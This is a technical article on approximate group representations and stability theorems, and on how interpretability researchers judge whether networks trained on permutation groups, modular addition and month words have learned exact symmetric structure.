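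As a simple example, let f rotate the plane by one degree for each run of a's, by minus one degree for each run of inverse a's, and not at all for b's. Then f rotates by one degree for "aaab" and by two degrees for "abab". The rotation for two joined strings differs from the sum of their separate rotations by at most one degree, so the defect is at most 0.017 in operator norm.

An exact representation ν by rotations of the plane assigns one fixed angle to a and another to b. If repeating either rotation produces a half-turn, or comes arbitrarily close to one, ν is almost 2 away from f, because f rotates a single run of any length by at most one degree. Otherwise, there is some number m for which repeating either rotation m times gives no net rotation. On the string of m a's followed by m b's, repeated 180 times, ν then gives no rotation but f gives a half-turn, so they are 2 apart.

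A researcher who tested only short strings might miss this failure and conclude that f was nearly trivial. On strings of up to 20 symbols, f is never more than 10 degrees from the trivial representation, and the half-turn needs at least 360 symbols.

Kazhdan found similar failures for surface groups, whose elements are loops on a closed surface with at least two holes, composed by joining them end to end. Burger and colleagues report that for every n of at least 2, there is a map from such a group into n×n unitary matrices that has a defect of at most 1/n but is at least 1/10 from every exact representation. For permutations, Becker and Chapman construct maps from the free group to permutations of k² points that have a defect of at most 2/k but are at least 1 − 5/k from every exact action, even one that uses extra points. With k = 100, the defect is at most 2 percent and the distance is at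 least 95 percent.

These examples do not affect clock arithmetic or S5, because both are finite. They could matter for a network that reads arbitrarily long strings of moves and undo commands, if two strings are equivalent only when cancellation makes them identical. This is an inference about where the theorem would apply.

### Checking only the defining relations

A researcher may fit matrices for a few generators, rather than for every group element, and check the relations that define the group. For two independent 100-hour clocks, the generator u advances the first clock by an hour, v advances the second by an hour, and the relations are u¹⁰⁰ = 1, v¹⁰⁰ = 1 and uv = vu. Checking these three equations is much easier than checking 100 million pairs of group elements, but it is a much weaker test.

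The standard counterexample comes from Dan Voiculescu in 1983, and Lubotzky and Salomon (2026), in *ℤ² is flexibly stable in the operator norm*, write it out explicitly. For n = 100, let S be the 100×100 matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, with the last moving to the first. Let Ω be the diagonal matrix that multiplies successive coordinates by phases of 0, 3.6, 7.2 degrees and so on. Both matrices return to the identity after exactly 100 multiplications. They also satisfy SΩ = ζΩS, where ζ is the phase of 3.6 degrees, so

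‖SΩ − ΩS‖ = |ζ − 1| = 2 sin 1.8° ≈ 0.063.

Two of the relations therefore hold exactly and the third nearly holds, but no pair of commuting unitary matrices is close to S and Ω in operator norm. Exel and Loring (1989) gave an elementary proof of this in *Almost commuting unitary matrices*, using an integer called the winding number.

For any two unitary matrices u and v, the eigenvalues of vuv⁻¹u⁻¹ are phases. The winding number is the sum of their angles, measured between −180 and 180 degrees, divided by 360. It is always a whole number because vuv⁻¹u⁻¹ has determinant 1. If u and v commute, every angle is zero, so the winding number is zero. For S and Ω, all 100 angles are 3.6 degrees in the same direction, so they add up to one full turn and the winding number is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the two matrices.

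If u and v change gradually, the winding number can change only when some eigenvalue reaches 180 degrees, which requires ‖uv − vu‖ to reach 2. If there were a commuting pair with each matrix within 0.9 of its counterpart, we could rotate S and Ω steadily to that pair. Each matrix would stay within 0.47 of its start during the first half of the rotation and within 0.47 of its end during the second half. Moving both matrices by 0.47 changes uv − vu by at most 4 × 0.47 = 1.88 in norm, so ‖uv − vu‖ would never exceed 0.063 + 1.88, which is below 2. The winding number therefore could not change to zero, as it must for a commuting pair. So at least one of the matrices must move by 0.9 or more.

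This does not contradict Kazhdan's theorem, which requires a small defect for every pair of elements. Suppose we represent a hours on the first clock and b on the second by SᵃΩᵇ. Moving one S past one Ω adds a phase of only 3.6 degrees, but moving ten S's past five Ω's takes 50 such swaps and adds 180 degrees. The two orders then differ by a factor of −1, so the defect is 2, the largest possible. Choosing the matrices other than S and Ω differently could not bring the defect down to 0.08 or less, because the bound of δ + 120δ² would then guarantee an exact representation within 0.85, and we have just seen that there is none.

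For small groups, a researcher can use the errors in the relations to bound the defect for all pairs. Reordering the moves on two twelve-hour clocks takes at most 6 × 6 = 36 swaps, counting backwards where that is shorter. If u and v are unitary and their commutation error is η, the defect is at most 36η plus the errors in u¹² = 1 and v¹² = 1. A commutation error of 0.001 contributes at most 0.036 to the defect.

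### How the obstruction can disappear

*Conditional representation stability, classification of ∗-homomorphisms, and relative eta invariants* (2024) notes that the winding number does not rule out a nearby commuting pair in the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm. In operator norm it can rule one out, but adding dimensions can remove the obstacle. Lubotzky and Salomon add a smaller copy of Voiculescu's matrices with the roles of S and Ω exchanged. Its winding number cancels the original one, and earlier theorems then guarantee a commuting pair near the enlarged matrices. The extra dimensions become a negligible share of the total as n grows. With n = 10,000, an extra block of 100 dimensions adds 1 percent. However, their theorem concerns limits and gives no distance for a particular n. Whether a negligible number of extra dimensions is also enough to repair three nearly commuting matrices is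 an open question.

*On almost commuting unitary matrices* (Dor-On, Hall and Kachkovskiy, 2025) gives a rate for two unitary matrices u and v with winding number zero. Some commuting pair lies within a total distance of C‖uv − vu‖^(2/15) from them, where the constant C does not depend on the dimension, but the paper does not give its value. Even if C were 1, the bound would be 0.69 for a commutator of norm 0.063, and a bound of 0.1 would require a commutator norm of about 0.00000003.

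Matrices fitted to a network's activations are usually real, which removes the obstruction. The non-real eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs with opposite angles, so the winding number of two nearly commuting real orthogonal matrices is always zero. Dor-On and colleagues' theorem then guarantees a commuting pair nearby, though it may be complex. A nonzero winding number can still appear if the analyst combines real activations into complex coordinates, such as by treating a cosine and a sine as one complex number. The analyst should then compute the winding number from the eigenvalues of vuv⁻¹u⁻¹.

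The meaning of "near" also changes when a researcher checks only relations. Chapman and Lubotzky (2023), in *Stability of homomorphisms, coverings and cocycles I*, study permutations this way and compare the approximate and exact maps only on the generators. This makes the problem trivial for the free group, which has no relations, because any matrices for a and b define an exact representation that agrees with them. Rolli's map is still far from that representation on long strings.

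The error can grow considerably even on the generators. Chapman and Lubotzky report that if two permutations fail to commute on a share ε of points, their distance from the nearest commuting pair can be of order √ε, even if that pair may act on extra points, and is at most of order ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, these distances are 0.10 and 0.32, up to constants.

### What to check

The analyst should first determine which group the claim is about, including which strings of moves count as the same element. If the group is finite or otherwise amenable, the general theorems apply. For a free group or a surface group, even a tiny defect on all pairs does not guarantee that an exact representation is near, so the analyst has to construct one and measure its distance directly.

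The defect is worth computing in both norms, because if the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm is small and the operator norm is near 1, a few directions carry most of the error. In that case, the rank of T(gh) − T(g)T(h), ignoring very small singular values, can suggest how many dimensions are missing, since cutting an exact representation down by k dimensions produces errors of rank at most k for every pair (g, h).

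To test for a missing dimension, the analyst can add principal components one at a time and refit. If the original cut-off split an irreducible representation, the defect should fall sharply once all the representation's dimensions are included. With decoded states, the analyst can instead look for a state that the decoder leaves out or merges with another.

Finally, the claim should specify which pairs of group elements (g, h) the analyst checked. Checking all pairs is best, but the result can still hold if a few have large errors. De Chiffre and colleagues' theorem requires only that, for each g, the error averaged over all h is below some ε. In operator norm, if ε is below 1/40, there is an exact representation of the same dimension within 71ε at every element. On S5, if one pair has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the average for the worst g is 1/120, so an exact representation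 lies within about 0.6. If the analyst checked only the generators and relations, they can't draw such a conclusion until they have bounded how the errors accumulate in longer products.

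## Deciding between several exact structures that nearly fit

Two exact structures may be equally close to a network's weights. This is rarely a problem for group representations, because a good fit to one rules out the others. The published disputes are about which kind of structure produces the network's answers, which is harder to settle.

### A close fit excludes other representations

A one-dimensional representation of a finite group sends each element to a phase. If π and ρ are different one-dimensional representations, their ratio χ(g) = π(g)/ρ(g) is also one, and |π(g) − ρ(g)| = |χ(g) − 1|. Shtern proves that a one-dimensional representation closer than √3 to 1 at every element must equal 1 everywhere. This is because any phase other than 1 has a power at least 120 degrees away from 1, and points 120 degrees apart on the unit circle are √3 apart. So π and ρ differ by at least √3,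 about 1.73, at some element, where the largest possible difference is 2.

On a twelve-hour clock, any two different frequencies are at least 120 degrees apart at some hour. Frequencies 1 and 5, for example, are 120 degrees apart at one o'clock, so no map can stay within 59 degrees of both. A clock with hours 29 degrees apart is never more than 11 degrees from frequency 1, so it misses every other frequency by at least 109 degrees at some hour. The argument depends on checking every hour, because two frequencies can be close at one hour and far apart at another. On a 113-hour clock, frequencies 14 and 15 are only 3.2 degrees apart at one o'clock.

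With larger matrices, a slight change of basis always gives another representation that fits about as well, but this is the same representation in different coordinates. Irreducible representations of equal size that are not related by a change of basis are far apart, with a root-mean-square distance over the group of exactly √2 in the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm. S5, the group of permutations of five objects, has two four-dimensional irreducible representations: the standard representation and its product with the sign. They agree on the 60 even permutations and are negatives of each other on the 60 odd ones, so a researcher who fitted matrices only for even permutations could not tell them apart.

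This identifies the representation, but a network's weights can fit a representation without the network multiplying that representation's matrices. Three research groups have studied the same small network for multiplying permutations and given three different descriptions of what it does.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each candidate c by the character of abc⁻¹. To test this, they correlated the logits with the character of every available representation. The correlation, which they call logit similarity, was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation and zero for the other four. Different characters are uncorrelated, so the squares of the two nonzero correlations add up to the share of variance that the characters explain together, which they report as 84.8 percent.

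They also deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss, the error that training minimises. Giving each of the 120 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.79.

| Deleted component | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Standard ρ(ab), from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Sign ρ(ab), from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| ρ(a), ρ(b) and the unexplained remainder, from the hidden layer | No increase |
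| Standard character, from the logits | 7.23 |
| Sign character, from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Both characters, from the logits | 7.60 |
| Everything else, from the logits | No increase |

Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 use only the standard representation, seven use only the sign representation, and two are never active. In the standard neurons, ρ(a) and ρ(b) account for 77 percent of the variance, and ρ(ab) accounts for only 11.3 percent. The deletions are therefore strong evidence that the answers depend on a small component that carries the product.

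They do not show how the neurons produce it. A hidden neuron adds one number from each input and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. For signs s and t, which are 1 or −1, this is enough to multiply them, because

max(0, s − t) = (1 + s − t − st)/2.

The three varying terms have equal variance, which matches Chughtai and colleagues' finding that ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) each make up a third of the variance of the sign neurons. They worked out this step only for one-dimensional representations. For the 4×4 matrices of the standard representation, they showed that the product is present but did not explain how adding and clipping creates it.

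### Comparing cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 on the permutations of six objects. They noticed that the numbers reaching a neuron from each input took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup H. They measured this for a function f on the group by

C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group).

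The score is zero if f is constant on every coset. Because the formula adds the variances instead of averaging them, a function unrelated to H scores close to the number of cosets when the cosets are large. After 100,000 training steps, one neuron scored 2.96 for a subgroup with six cosets. The average variance within a coset was therefore about half the total variance, and differences between cosets already accounted for the other half. By step 130,000 the score had fallen below 0.00001.

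S5 has 156 subgroups, and Stander and colleagues searched for the one that gave each neuron its lowest score. Such a search has to leave out the one-element subgroup, because its cosets have no variance. There is little risk here that searching so many candidates produced matches by chance. A random function would score about 2 for the subgroup of even permutations and more for the smaller subgroups, whereas over 99.2 percent of the neurons scored below 1, most of them below 0.000001.

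Their explanation of how such neurons multiply permutations can be illustrated by checking whether the product sends object 5 to place 1. The right-hand permutation acts first and sends object 5 to some place p. The left-hand permutation then sends whatever is in place q to place 1. The product therefore sends object 5 to place 1 exactly when p = q. In their example, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the left-hand permutation for q = 1 to 5, and the negatives of these values from the right-hand one for p = 1 to 5. The two inputs sum to zero only if p = q. All left-hand permutations with the same q form a coset, as do all right-hand permutations with the same p.

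ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. If either neuron is active, the product does not send object 5 to place 1, and the output layer gives higher scores to candidate permutations that also don't send it there. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues checked whether these neurons account for the networks' accuracy by removing every neuron with a score of 1 or more. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two. The median network had 24 neurons with scores above 0.00001, and median accuracy stayed at 100 percent without them.

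Coset counting also explains the logit similarity. The standard character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. For abc⁻¹, the number left in place equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, which is the number of these cosets that ab and c share. A network that counted shared cosets would therefore produce the standard character without multiplying any matrices, so the correlation of 0.767 is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

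Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign. They also found that the output weights of neurons that concentrate on the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons whose subgroups are only conjugate, meaning the same up to relabelling the objects, even though such neurons often share an irreducible representation. This suggests that the coset is a more informative label for a neuron than the irreducible representation.

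### Projecting a finite set of vectors

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a structure that explains both sets of observations. An irreducible representation may have a finite set of vectors that its matrices only rearrange among themselves. For the permutations of three objects, the corners of an equilateral triangle form such a set. For the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors u₁ to u₅ in four dimensions. The weights of networks trained on two other groups contained the corners of a tetrahedron and of an icosahedron.

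Each neuron projects these vectors onto a fixed direction v. As the input permutation changes, the projection takes only five values, one per vector, so it is constant on cosets. The five vectors sum to zero, so their projections must too, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do. The coset explanation would also allow 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 from one input, since the opposite numbers from the other input would cancel them just as well. But these values include a constant part, which belongs to the trivial representation, so the coset explanation does not explain why each trained neuron uses only one irreducible representation.

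In the complete circuit there is a neuron for every ordered pair (i, j), and together they give candidate c the score

−sum over i, j of (uᵢ · ρ(c)uⱼ) · max(0, uᵢ · ρ(a)v − v · ρ(b)uⱼ).

Since ρ(a⁻¹) and ρ(b) only shuffle the vectors, we can relabel them as p = ρ(a⁻¹)uᵢ and q = ρ(b)uⱼ without changing the sum. The score becomes

−sum over p, q of (p · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q) · max(0, v · (p − q)).

The logit for c now depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. The logits are therefore equivariant, as well as the answers.

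The right answer scores highest if the five vectors' projections onto v are all different. Let the vectors have length 1, so that two different ones have a dot product of −1/4. Terms with p = q vanish. At the right answer, every other term has a factor of −1/4 and adds to the score. At a wrong answer, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ moves some vector q to a different vector p. The factor for that pair becomes 1, and the score falls if p has a larger projection onto v than q does. Shuffling the vectors doesn't change the total of their projections, so every wrong answer moves at least one vector to one with a larger projection, and therefore scores lower.

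Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group is a projection of this kind exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions, combining the matrix entries of one irreducible representation and being constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup. Neither condition is enough alone. For instance, the standard character uses a single representation, but it can't be constant on such cosets because it reaches its maximum only at the identity.

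Their explanation also accounts for an earlier finding. Across 50 training runs, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have four dimensions. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has five members for the standard representation and ten for the product. A complete circuit needs at least the square of that number of neurons, so the standard representation needs at least 25 of the 128 available neurons and the product needs at least 100.

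Later work has mostly accepted the reconciliation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two earlier explanations as unified and its own construction, which uses rank-one matrices, as essentially equivalent to the projections. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says only that trained networks use a subset of the irreducible representations, which is compatible with all three explanations.

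Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 S5 networks they trained. They discovered this because the accuracy guarantees they computed from their explanation failed for the rest. In many of those networks, the direction v varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. Yet each neuron in every network used one representation and was nearly constant on cosets, so all 100 networks passed both earlier tests. An explanation of how neurons work together can therefore be wrong even when the statistics for individual neurons are near-perfect.

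### Interventions that several explanations predict

Stander and colleagues also altered their trained networks to test the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole clock, so these networks can't be comparing cosets.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
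|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

The clock networks had less training and a higher loss before the interventions, but every intervention had the same kind of effect as on S5. The most surprising result was that replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ on S5 and from 0.071 to 0.0045 on the clock. Stander and colleagues took the S5 improvement as evidence for cosets because the matrix explanation does not predict it. Wu and colleagues explain the improvement by writing max(0, x) as (x + |x|)/2. In their circuit the x/2 parts cancel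 across neurons, so switching to |x| doubles the useful signal, and a network that already answers correctly becomes more confident.

They did not repeat the removal of neurons by coset score, so that result still supports the claim that the coset neurons matter, though it fits the projected vectors equally well. Anyone using an intervention to choose between structures should first try it on a network that can't contain the favoured one. If the effect is the same there, the intervention can still refute the claim that a network learned the favoured structure, but it offers little support for it.

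### Clocks without cosets

Researchers studying modular addition had a similar dispute. Nanda and colleagues described a procedure that composes rotations. Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock and contrasted it with their averaging procedure, the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at the summed inputs, before ReLU, to all first-layer neurons of one frequency. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in these sums, and the points filled a disc, whereas composed rotations would have put them on a circle.

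They also prove that the shape depends on how the cosines for a and b are shifted within each neuron. It is a disc if the two shifts are always equal, and a torus in four dimensions if they vary independently. The torus appeared in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. If this analysis is right, the distinction between Clock and Pizza is mainly of historical interest for the first layer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that cosines of a + b do appear in later layers of deeper transformers.

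That paper tries to explain clocks and permutations together by loosening the definition of a coset. Consider a neuron whose weights follow a cosine of frequency 11. On a 66-hour clock, six hours turn the cosine through one full turn, so the neuron has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, and these eleven hours form a coset. On a 67-hour clock, six hours fall 5.4 degrees short of a full turn, so the value drops from 1 at hour 0 to 0.89 five six-hour steps away in either direction. The eleven hours reached by these steps, including hour 0, are not a coset, since 67 is prime, but the neuron has almost the same value at all of them.

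The general definition starts from the step d that moves the cosine's angle by the smallest possible amount. (For frequency 11 on the 67-hour clock, d is 61, which is the same as six hours back.) An approximate coset is any run of hours

c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d.

McCracken and colleagues argue that networks combine such runs much as the Chinese remainder theorem combines remainders. On a 91-hour clock, the theorem says that an hour is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the hour must be 10. In the approximate version, each frequency picks out a run of hours around the right answer, and only the right answer is near the centre of every run.

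They estimate how many frequencies this takes by treating the frequencies as random. About log n frequencies (natural logarithm) give an even chance that the right answer on an n-hour clock scores higher than every other answer by at least 15 percent of the highest possible score. For a 113-hour clock, log n is about 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies. The derivation is heuristic because its approximation of the cosine is inaccurate at large angles.

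In their experiments, cosines closely fitted the first-layer neurons across many architectures and training settings. On the 66-hour clock, the networks tended to learn frequencies that have exact cosets. McCracken, Wei and colleagues report both exact and approximate cosets in networks trained to compose the rotations and reflections of a polygon (*The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*).

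The experiments are good evidence that the neurons follow cosines but weaker evidence that the networks learn approximate cosets. In their main theorem, McCracken and colleagues state that first-layer neurons with cosine weights are active only on approximate cosets, and they acknowledge in the appendix that any sinusoidal function satisfies it. Their definition of an approximate coset also lets k₁ and k₂ be as large as n, so the whole clock qualifies. Saying that a network has learned approximate cosets therefore adds nothing testable to saying that its neurons follow cosines, unless the researcher also specifies how long the runs are and how much the neuron may vary along them.

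### Exact with noise, or approximate by definition

A researcher describing such a network can name an exact object and treat the misfit as noise, or name an object that is approximate by definition. The evidence from permutation networks mostly supports the exact description, because their coset scores are so close to zero. For clocks, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of the embeddings a robust regularity across earlier studies. McCracken and colleagues themselves found that a single cosine fits the neurons better as networks become wider, which is expected if the other frequencies are noise. Unlike an approximate coset, an exact object also comes with an equation, so a researcher can measure how far the network violates that equation and apply stability theorems.

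The case for the approximate description is that requiring exact cosets would put similar networks in different categories. McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between neurons whose frequencies have exact cosets and those whose frequencies don't. It would be odd to explain frequency 11 by cosets on a 66-hour clock and by something unrelated on a 67-hour clock. Still, the preference for exact cosets on the 66-hour clock suggests that they have some advantage when they are available.

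These two descriptions can both be correct because they concern different deviations. McCracken and colleagues show that a cosine weight is a projection of an exact rotation matrix onto a line, the same form that Wu and colleagues found for permutations. Any departure of the weights from the best-fitting cosine is noise, which more width may reduce. The drop from 1 to 0.89 along the run of eleven hours comes from the cosine itself and would remain even if every weight fit the cosine exactly.

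The logits of clock networks also deviate in the second way. The rotations of a clock with a prime number of hours can't shuffle any set of points smaller than the clock itself, so the complete circuit for 113 hours would need 113² = 12,769 neurons for each frequency. Wu and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer neurons, with phases spread around the circle, which Yip, Agrawal and Gross had already found in trained networks. Even with infinitely many perfect neurons, this method's logits are not equivariant, because they follow the formula that Zhong and colleagues had fitted to a Pizza network, in which the height of the peak depends on a − b.

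Anyone making a claim about such a network should therefore report two numbers, the distance from the weights to the exact cosine and the departure from equivariance that the exact cosine would produce. If the measured departure matches the second number, further training toward the same cosines won't remove it.

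## Where the approximate symmetry comes from

A circle in a network's activations may be there because training drives the weights towards an exact representation, because the training data already have the symmetry, or because the method of analysis turns almost any smooth data into waves and loops. How much misfit to accept depends on the source. If training is converging on an exact representation, the misfit should shrink as training continues. If the data are only roughly symmetric, the network may be reproducing their irregularities, and more training won't remove them. If the analysis produced the loop, even a very close fit is not evidence of learned symmetry.

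### Training towards an exact representation

The main theoretical reason to treat misfit as noise is the theorem of He and colleagues in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by which each neuron of an idealised two-layer network converges to a single irreducible representation. Besides continuous training on the complete multiplication table, the proof makes three simplifying assumptions:

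- The neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU.
- Training starts from random weights and keeps each neuron's lists of weights at a fixed length.
- The outputs are scaled down so far that all answers start almost equally probable, which lets a simpler loss stand in for the usual one.

The simpler loss limits the result. He and colleagues show that the two losses lead to nearly the same weights over a fixed period if the scale is small enough, but their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time. The neurons reach an exact representation only as time goes to infinity, so the theorem does not prove that training on the usual loss ever produces one.

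A neuron's weight for group element g could in principle combine all the entries of the matrix ρ(g), which takes nine coefficients for a 3×3 representation. As part of the theorem, He and colleagues also prove that the matrix of coefficients converges to rank one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. The weight for g then has the form v · ρ(g)u (or its real part, if ρ is complex). Wu and colleagues found this kind of projection in permutation networks. The coefficient matrix for the neuron's output also becomes proportional to the product of the coefficient matrices for its two inputs. On a clock, where these matrices are single complex numbers, this is the familiar rule that the two input phases add up to the output phase.

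He and colleagues tested this on a group of 21 elements that has 3×3 representations. They tracked the ratio of the second-largest to the largest singular value of each coefficient matrix, which is zero when the matrix has rank one, and the cosine similarity between the matrices that should be proportional. During training the ratio fell towards 0 and the similarity rose towards 1. Both are good measures of deviation for networks of this kind.

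The proof does not cover ReLU, although He and colleagues report that networks learn similar features with either activation. A short calculation suggests how ReLU may change the result. Take a neuron on a p-hour clock whose input weights are exact cosines of frequency k and phase φ. Early in training, the update to its output weight for hour c depends on the neuron's average activity over all pairs of hours that add up to c. With squaring, that average is a constant plus a cosine of frequency k. With ReLU, on a large clock, it is close to a multiple of |cos(πkc/p + φ)|, which also contains frequencies 2k and 3k, at 20 percent and about 9 percent of the strength of frequency k. A ReLU neuron may therefore learn a cosine with weak components at higher frequencies, which would be part of the solution rather than noise. These components were not conspicuous in the 23-hour ReLU network, where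 He and colleagues found that pure cosines fitted the weights almost perfectly.

### How the deviation changes during training

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained networks to do modular arithmetic, to give distances between points in a graph, and to compare people by age, height or weight. They describe the same three stages in each task. First, the network memorises its training examples. Then its predictions come to respect the symmetries of the task, and it starts answering unseen cases correctly. Finally, its embeddings settle into a low-dimensional shape, such as a circle for addition.

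For addition, Hwang and Park use the symmetries x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). They measure violations by using the KL divergence to compare the network's predicted probabilities for inputs that should have the same answer. In 20 runs per task, the networks that answered every unseen case correctly were those whose violation fell below a certain level, though the boundary was slightly blurred. That alone is weak evidence that symmetry causes generalisation, because a network that is confidently right about every sum must give matching predictions for x + y and y + x. They provide better evidence by showing that training methods designed to encourage the symmetry made networks generalise sooner.

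The order of events matters more than its cause when judging a misfit. If the embeddings become organised last, a network can be perfectly accurate while its circle is still rough, and someone who stops training at that point will measure a larger deviation than they would later. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, seems to cause much of this late improvement. He and colleagues also divide training on modular addition into three stages, and in the last two, weight decay removes residual noise and sharpens the frequencies.

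Weight decay is not always necessary for accuracy. Hwang and Park trained a two-layer network without it on 80 percent of the sums, and the network became perfectly accurate. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025), networks trained on 40 percent of the sums for a 71-hour clock generalised with a little weight decay but not without it. Hwang and Park's network may have managed without weight decay because it trained on a larger share of the sums.

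A researcher can tell whether a deviation is still shrinking, and toward what value, by measuring it at evenly spaced points in training. Suppose it is 8, 4, 2 and then 1 percent. It halves each time, so it is heading for zero. He et al. prove exponential convergence of this kind for clocks and other commutative groups, under some further assumptions. If the measurements are instead 8, 5, 3.5 and 2.75 percent, the drops of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 percentage points also halve each time. If that pattern continues, the drops will total 6 points and the deviation will approach 2 percent.

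A deviation that shrinks toward zero suggests an exact object plus noise that training has not yet removed, as long as the activations are not shrinking at the same rate. For clocks, He and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that if their phases start out aligned, the one with the largest random initial weight comes to dominate. The remaining noise should therefore consist of other frequencies that happened to start strong in that neuron, and these should change with a new random start.

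A deviation might level off above zero for several reasons. The training steps may be too large for the network to settle, in which case a lower learning rate should reduce the deviation. There may also be too little data. Tian proves that, with squared activations and the full multiplication table, a neuron learning independently of the others can settle only on features that are single irreducible representations. With too few examples, it can also settle on features that do not generalise, so more data should help.

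The exact solution can also deviate from symmetry, as in the clock networks whose logits are not equivariant even with perfect cosines. In the limit of infinitely many neurons with squared activations, He and colleagues show that the logits for a + b on a clock with an odd number of hours have a peak of height 2 at the right answer and "ghost" peaks of height 1 at a + a and b + b. Moving a forward by one hour moves the main peak by one hour and the ghost at a + a by two. Unlike noise, this kind of deviation recurs in every run.

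### Circles that come from text

Language models represent the months of the year roughly as a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that such a circle can come directly from how often words appear near each other. They analyse word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from these counts. Their main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January would then be as strongly associated with March as June is with August.

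The circle follows in three steps.

1. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, the dot products between the months' vectors reproduce a 12×12 table of their associations.
2. Under translation symmetry, each row of this table is the row above it moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are cosines and sines that go a whole number of times around the year.
3. The principal components of the embeddings are these eigenvectors. Plotting the strongest cosine against its matching sine gives a circle.

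Moving every month forward by one rotates each cosine–sine pair, so in this idealised case the embeddings carry an exact representation of the twelve-hour clock. They carry several frequencies, however. In the text that Karkada and colleagues examined, associations fall off roughly exponentially with distance. For many evenly spaced words, the amplitude of frequency n is then

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

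where σ sets how slowly the associations fade. Whatever the value of σ, frequency 2 has at least half the amplitude of frequency 1. Someone who compares the months with a single circle will therefore find a large misfit even if the symmetry is perfect, because the remainder contains other exact frequencies.

Years do not wrap around, and for them Karkada and colleagues derive an open, rippling curve. Its components are still waves, but each has a different frequency, and the frequencies are not whole numbers. Shifting sin(kx) by a year requires cos(kx) with the same k, which the curve lacks. So no matrix acting on a few leading components moves every year exactly to the next. A model can still read the date from this smooth curve, but the curve is not a group representation.

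These predictions closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. Even after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between months from a table covering 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in the right order around a circle. The months' places in the year can be recovered from other seasonal words alone, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach", which goes with August. Number words such as "one" and "seventeen", which have no season, did not bring the circle back.

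The month "May" is an example of deviation that comes from the data. "May" is also an ordinary verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the plot for this experiment. When they gave a language model a prompt that made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. The misfit therefore came from the word's other meaning rather than from random noise.

A researcher can check whether a network inherited its deviations from the training text by building the same association table from that text and averaging it along its diagonals, which gives the nearest perfectly symmetric table. If the network's dot products depart from symmetry in the same places as the text's table, the deviations probably come from the text. This check extends the theory, which Karkada and colleagues prove only for word embeddings and which does not explain how language models adapt a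 word's vector to its context.

The circle alone is very weak evidence about how a model computes. A word-embedding model has the circle even though it never calculates which month comes five months after November. A language model may well use its circle for such questions, and Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which models do use this kind of geometry. But showing this requires interventions on the circle, because the training text is enough to explain why the circle exists.

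### Waves from principal component analysis

Data with no symmetry can also produce waves, through almost the same mathematics. If neighbouring points are similar and distant ones are not, the table of similarities looks much like the one for the years, and its leading eigenvectors are slow waves. Maxwell Shinn demonstrated this for brain recordings in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) explains that signals that are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, give oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Very different datasets can therefore have nearly identical components, so one cannot tell from the components what produced the data.

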